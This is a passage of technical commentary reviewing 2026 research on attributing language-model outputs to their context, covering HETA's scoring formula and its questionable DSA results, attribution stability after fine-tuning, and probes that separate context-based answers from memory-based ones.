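Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, combine attention, gradients and perturbation. Their experiments leave out one part at a time, so they bear directly on whether the three complement one another. The score of token i for the target is

HETA(i) = Mᵢ(βSᵢ + γIᵢ),

with both β and γ normally set to 0.5. The three parts are:

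- **Attention flow, Mᵢ.** This is a form of attention rollout that follows only paths ending at the target's position and takes account of the size of the value vectors. The flows of all the tokens sum to 1.
- **Curvature, Sᵢ.** This measures the size of the second derivatives of the target's log-probability with respect to the token's embedding. The full table of second derivatives, called the Hessian, is too large to compute, so the method estimates what it needs by multiplying the Hessian by random vectors of +1s and −1s.
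- **Masking effect, Iᵢ.** This is the KL divergence between the model's predictions with and without the token.

Pramanik and colleagues added curvature because a gradient can be zero even if a larger change to the input would alter the output. Curvature helps at a minimum, such as x² at x = 0, where the slope is 0 but the second derivative is 2. It doesn't help on a flat stretch, such as min(x, 1) at x = 2, where both are 0, and their main example is a flat stretch. The estimate also leaves out interactions between tokens, because it uses only the part of the Hessian that links a token's embedding to itself.

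Because the method multiplies by attention flow, a token that receives little attention gets a low score even if masking it has a large effect. Suppose "1932" has an attention flow of 0.1 and a masking effect of 1.7, while "grey" has a flow of 0.5 and an effect of 0.2. If both have a curvature of 1, "1932" scores 0.1 × (0.5 + 0.85) = 0.135 and "grey" scores 0.5 × (0.5 + 0.1) = 0.3. The score also cannot show whether a token made the target more or less likely, because none of its parts can be negative.

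HETA still needs the computation that removal does, because its masking term requires another run of the model for every token. It adds attention and gradients to perturbation rather than replacing it.

### The mixed-passage test

To test HETA, Pramanik and colleagues built 2,000 passages, each with text from a story summary in the dataset NarrativeQA followed by supporting text for a science question in SciQ. In one example, a woman returns to her village after a winter storm, and the next sentence states that photosynthesis occurs mainly in leaves. The question is where in the plant photosynthesis mainly takes place. A good attribution for "leaves" should credit only the science text.

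Their measure, Dependent Sentence Attribution (DSA), first rescales the scores so that they sum to 1 over the passage. In the appendix's definition, it is then

DSA = total score of the labelled science tokens − total score of the story tokens.

The table shows the results for five of the ten methods. ReAgent is an earlier attribution method for generative models that does not depend on their architecture.

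| Method | GPT-J | LLaMA | Phi-3 | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HETA | 4.80 | 5.10 | 4.25 | 4.65 |
| ReAgent | 3.60 | 3.78 | 3.35 | 3.50 |
| ContextCite | −0.12 | −0.09 | −0.18 | −0.14 |
| Integrated Gradients | −0.34 | −0.28 | −0.41 | −0.31 |
| Attention rollout | −0.44 | −0.39 | −0.52 | −0.41 |

A method's DSA is 1 if it gives all its credit to the labelled tokens and −1 if it gives all its credit to the story. HETA scored up to 5.10, which is outside this range. Negative scores can produce such values. For example, 3 for the labelled tokens and −2 for the story add up to 1 and give a DSA of 5. But HETA's scores cannot be negative, and neither the main text nor the appendix explains the discrepancy.

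All ten methods scored either between −0.52 and −0.09 or above 2, so their scores may not all be on the same scale. A negative DSA is also not necessarily worse than chance. If a passage has 40 tokens, of which 20 belong to the story and 4 are labelled, giving every token the same score results in a DSA of 0.1 − 0.5 = −0.4. Without an explanation of the scale, the table is not reliable evidence that HETA beats the other methods.

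A smaller problem is that the table's caption calls the labels human annotations, although two AI models, GPT-4o and GPT-5 Thinking, produced them. The test used the tokens that both models had marked. Two human experts also labelled 200 of the passages. Judged by the experts' labels, about 93% of the tokens marked by both AI models were correct, and the two models had found about 88% of the tokens they should have. The labels are therefore probably a good guide to which words support the answer, but a weaker guide to which words the tested model used, because many language models can answer that photosynthesis happens in leaves without the passage.

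HETA's advantage also depends heavily on the measure. One measure, Soft-NC, masks tokens at random, with probabilities based on their attribution scores. With GPT-J on LongRA, a test of links between distant words, HETA scored 10.3 on Soft-NC and the next best method scored 2.05. In an ordinary deletion test with the same model and dataset, HETA scored 0.60 and another method, GiLOT, scored 0.59.

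### What happens without one of HETA's parts

Pramanik and colleagues also tested HETA with parts missing. The table gives averages for GPT-J.

| Version | Soft-NC | DSA |
|---|---|---|
| Full HETA | 9.78 | 4.70 |
| Attention flow only | 3.12 | 2.21 |
| Curvature only | 2.89 | 2.97 |
| Masking effect only | 2.23 | 2.74 |
| Curvature and masking, no attention flow | 4.31 | 1.68 |

The DSA figures are hard to reconcile with the formula. The full version is far ahead of every reduced one, which would suggest that the parts complement one another strongly. But when two non-negative scores are added and rescaled to sum to 1, the result is a weighted average of the two rescaled scores, so on any one passage the DSA of the combination must lie between the DSAs of its parts.

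It is unclear whether the curvature-only and masking-only versions still include attention flow. If they don't, the last row combines the two and should have a DSA of roughly 2.74 to 2.97, not 1.68. If they do, the full method combines them and its DSA should be in that range, not 4.70. The averages could fall outside the range if the weighting happened to favour the worse part on most passages in the first case, or the better part in the second, but nothing in the method makes that likely.

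Another test gives more plausible numbers. Pramanik and colleagues took a context without the evidence for an answer, copied in value vectors from a context that had it, and checked whether any of the five highest-scoring tokens belonged to the evidence. Averaged over four models, full HETA succeeded in 86% of cases. It succeeded in 77% without curvature, 73% without the masking effect and 70% without attention flow, while ContextCite succeeded in 58%. This suggests that each part of HETA adds something the other two lack. The support for combining the three families is modest, though, because the result comes from the same study as the unexplained DSA scores.

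### When the model already knows the fact

Removal can give a score near zero to a sentence whose fact the model learned in training. In an example from Trinh and colleagues, the context correctly states that df.append(), a command in the Python library pandas, works in version 1.x. If the model learned this in training, a user who trusts the sentence's low score might discard the evidence needed to check the answer.

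To study this, they controlled what the models had learned. Their dataset, WMDP-Cyber++, has 1,987 multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity. They built and used it as follows:

1. For each question, they retrieved three segments of text from a collection that they would use for training and three from a collection that they would not. GPT-4o helped to select the most relevant segments.
2. They shuffled the six segments, and GPT-4o joined them into one readable document, keeping track of where each segment came from.
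3. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B on the first collection and compared the attributions before and after.

The training clearly had an effect. Without any context, Llama's accuracy rose from 42.2% to 76.6% and that of Qwen3-8B from 53.8% to 96.8%.

The study covered ContextCite, AttriBoT (the faster version of leave-one-out), TracLLM and TokenShapley. TracLLM repeatedly splits the context in half and keeps the most promising pieces. It scores each piece by how much it contributes to the answer on its own or by how much removing it weakens the answer. TokenShapley compares the model's internal vectors for the answer with those for the context.

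Trinh and colleagues measured how closely each method's ranking of the six segments before training matched its ranking after training. Their measure is 1 for identical rankings and gives most weight to the top positions. Two random orders of six segments would score just over 0.3 on average. The last column gives the LDS for Llama on questions about Wikipedia articles. The LDS measures how well a method's scores predict the effects of random removals.

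| Method | Agreement, Llama 3 8B | Agreement, Qwen3-8B | Agreement, Qwen3-32B | LDS, Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.56 | 0.97 |
| TokenShapley | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.39 |
| AttriBoT | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.47 | 0.88 |
| TracLLM | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.64 |

Several of the agreement scores are close to chance. After training, the scores from ContextCite, AttriBoT and TracLLM also shifted lower, while those from TokenShapley, which does not use the answer's probability, changed only slightly. ContextCite predicted the effects of removal almost perfectly in one test, but its ranking changed a great deal after the model had learned more. A high LDS therefore does not guarantee that the scores will stay the same when the model learns the facts in the text.

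The change is less clearly a mistake. Trinh and colleagues argue that a segment which contributes to an answer should keep its score even after the model has learned the same information. But if influence means the effect of removing the segment, it does fall when the model can answer from memory, so a lower score is accurate. A score that never changed would come closer to measuring whether the text supports the answer. The study also does not include a comparison with models fine-tuned on unrelated text, so some of the change in rankings may come from fine-tuning in general or from near-ties between segments.

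They also tested, using the models before training, whether the top-ranked segments were enough for a correct answer and whether the model could answer correctly without them. TracLLM did best in seven of nine comparisons. With Qwen3-32B, TracLLM's top three segments alone recovered all the accuracy that the full context had added, but removing them eliminated only 44% of that gain. The remaining segments could evidently replace much of the missing information.

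### Telling the two kinds of segment apart

Trinh and colleagues then tested whether the scores could be used to identify which segments the model had seen in training. None of the four methods was designed for this, so the team added rules that turn scores into labels. For AttriBoT and TokenShapley, they counted a segment as a contribution from the context if it received at least an equal share (here, one sixth) of the total positive score, and as knowledge from the model's weights otherwise. The rule for ContextCite and TracLLM also depended on how well the model could produce the answer without any context.

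Half of the segments came from each source, so random guessing would be right half the time. All four methods scored close to 0.5 on all three models, and the best result was 0.52, for TokenShapley on Llama. For Llama and Qwen3-8B, Trinh and colleagues also tried every possible cut-off between high and low scores, and the results were still close to chance, so the rules were not the only problem.

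The design makes the task very hard for methods based on removal. It includes only questions that the model, given no context, got wrong before training and right afterwards. The trained model can therefore answer without any of the six segments, and removing one may have little effect whether or not the model had seen it before. The labels also give only the source of each segment, not how the model used it. A segment from outside the training data may state a fact that the model had learned from another text.

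The result of about 0.5 is therefore not evidence that the methods misjudge the effects of removal, but it does confirm that a low score alone does not justify calling a passage irrelevant.

### Probes for context and memory

Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, trained probes to tell whether an answer came from the context or from the model's memory. Probes are small classifiers that take a model's internal vectors as input. Once trained, they don't require removing parts of the context, because they use vectors that the model computes anyway.

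A procedure called AttriWiki created the training examples from Wikipedia passages and the names in them. For each name, it first uses three kinds of prompt to test whether the model can recall the name without seeing it. If the model can, GPT-4o-mini deletes the name from the passage, so the model has to answer from memory. Otherwise the name stays, and the model has to take it from the passage. The passage then ends with an unfinished sentence, such as "The author of the novel is named", which the model completes. The procedure produced about 24,000 to 27,000 examples for each of three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

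Brink and colleagues got their best results with simple probes that combine information from several layers. On new AttriWiki examples, a linear probe had an F1 score of 0.91 to 0.92 at the first token of the answer and 0.94 to 0.96 at the end of the name. Classifiers given only the text of the passages scored about 0.65 to 0.68, so the wording contained some of the information needed to identify the answer's source, but not most of it.

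The probe also did well on two other sets of questions, with accuracies between 0.92 and nearly 1. One set had no supporting passages, so the model had to answer from memory. The other had passages containing answers the model did not know. A probe could do well on both just by detecting whether there was a passage, so Brink and colleagues also paired facts the model knew with unrelated passages. The probe still attributed 92% of these answers to memory.

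A harder version used unrelated passages that happened to contain the correct answer. On Llama-3.1-8B, the linear probe's accuracy fell to 0.724 and a more complex probe's fell to 0.541, barely better than guessing. The probes had thus partly learned to detect whether the answer appears in the text. The word in the passage may also have influenced some of the answers, which would make the labels for those answers wrong.

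If the model knew the fact and the passage also stated it, the probe attributed 87.1% of the answers to the context. In the same situation, removing the relevant sentence could give it a score near zero, because the model would still answer correctly. Both results could be right, since the model may read the date of the bridge from the prompt when it is there and recall it from training when it is not. But the true source of the answer is unknown in these cases, and the probe was not trained on such cases, so the 87.1% is an unconfirmed prediction.

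Knowing the source of an answer can help find mistakes. When the model could answer from memory but the probe indicated that it had relied on an irrelevant passage, errors were up to about 70% more common. When the answer was in the passage but the probe indicated that the model had relied on memory, errors were about 30% more common. Many answers were wrong even when the model had used the right source.

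The probe gives one label for the whole answer, so it cannot replace a method that scores individual sentences. It can indicate that "1932" came from the context, but not which sentence supplied it. Each model also needs its own probe, and the probe may need new training examples if the model later learns new facts.
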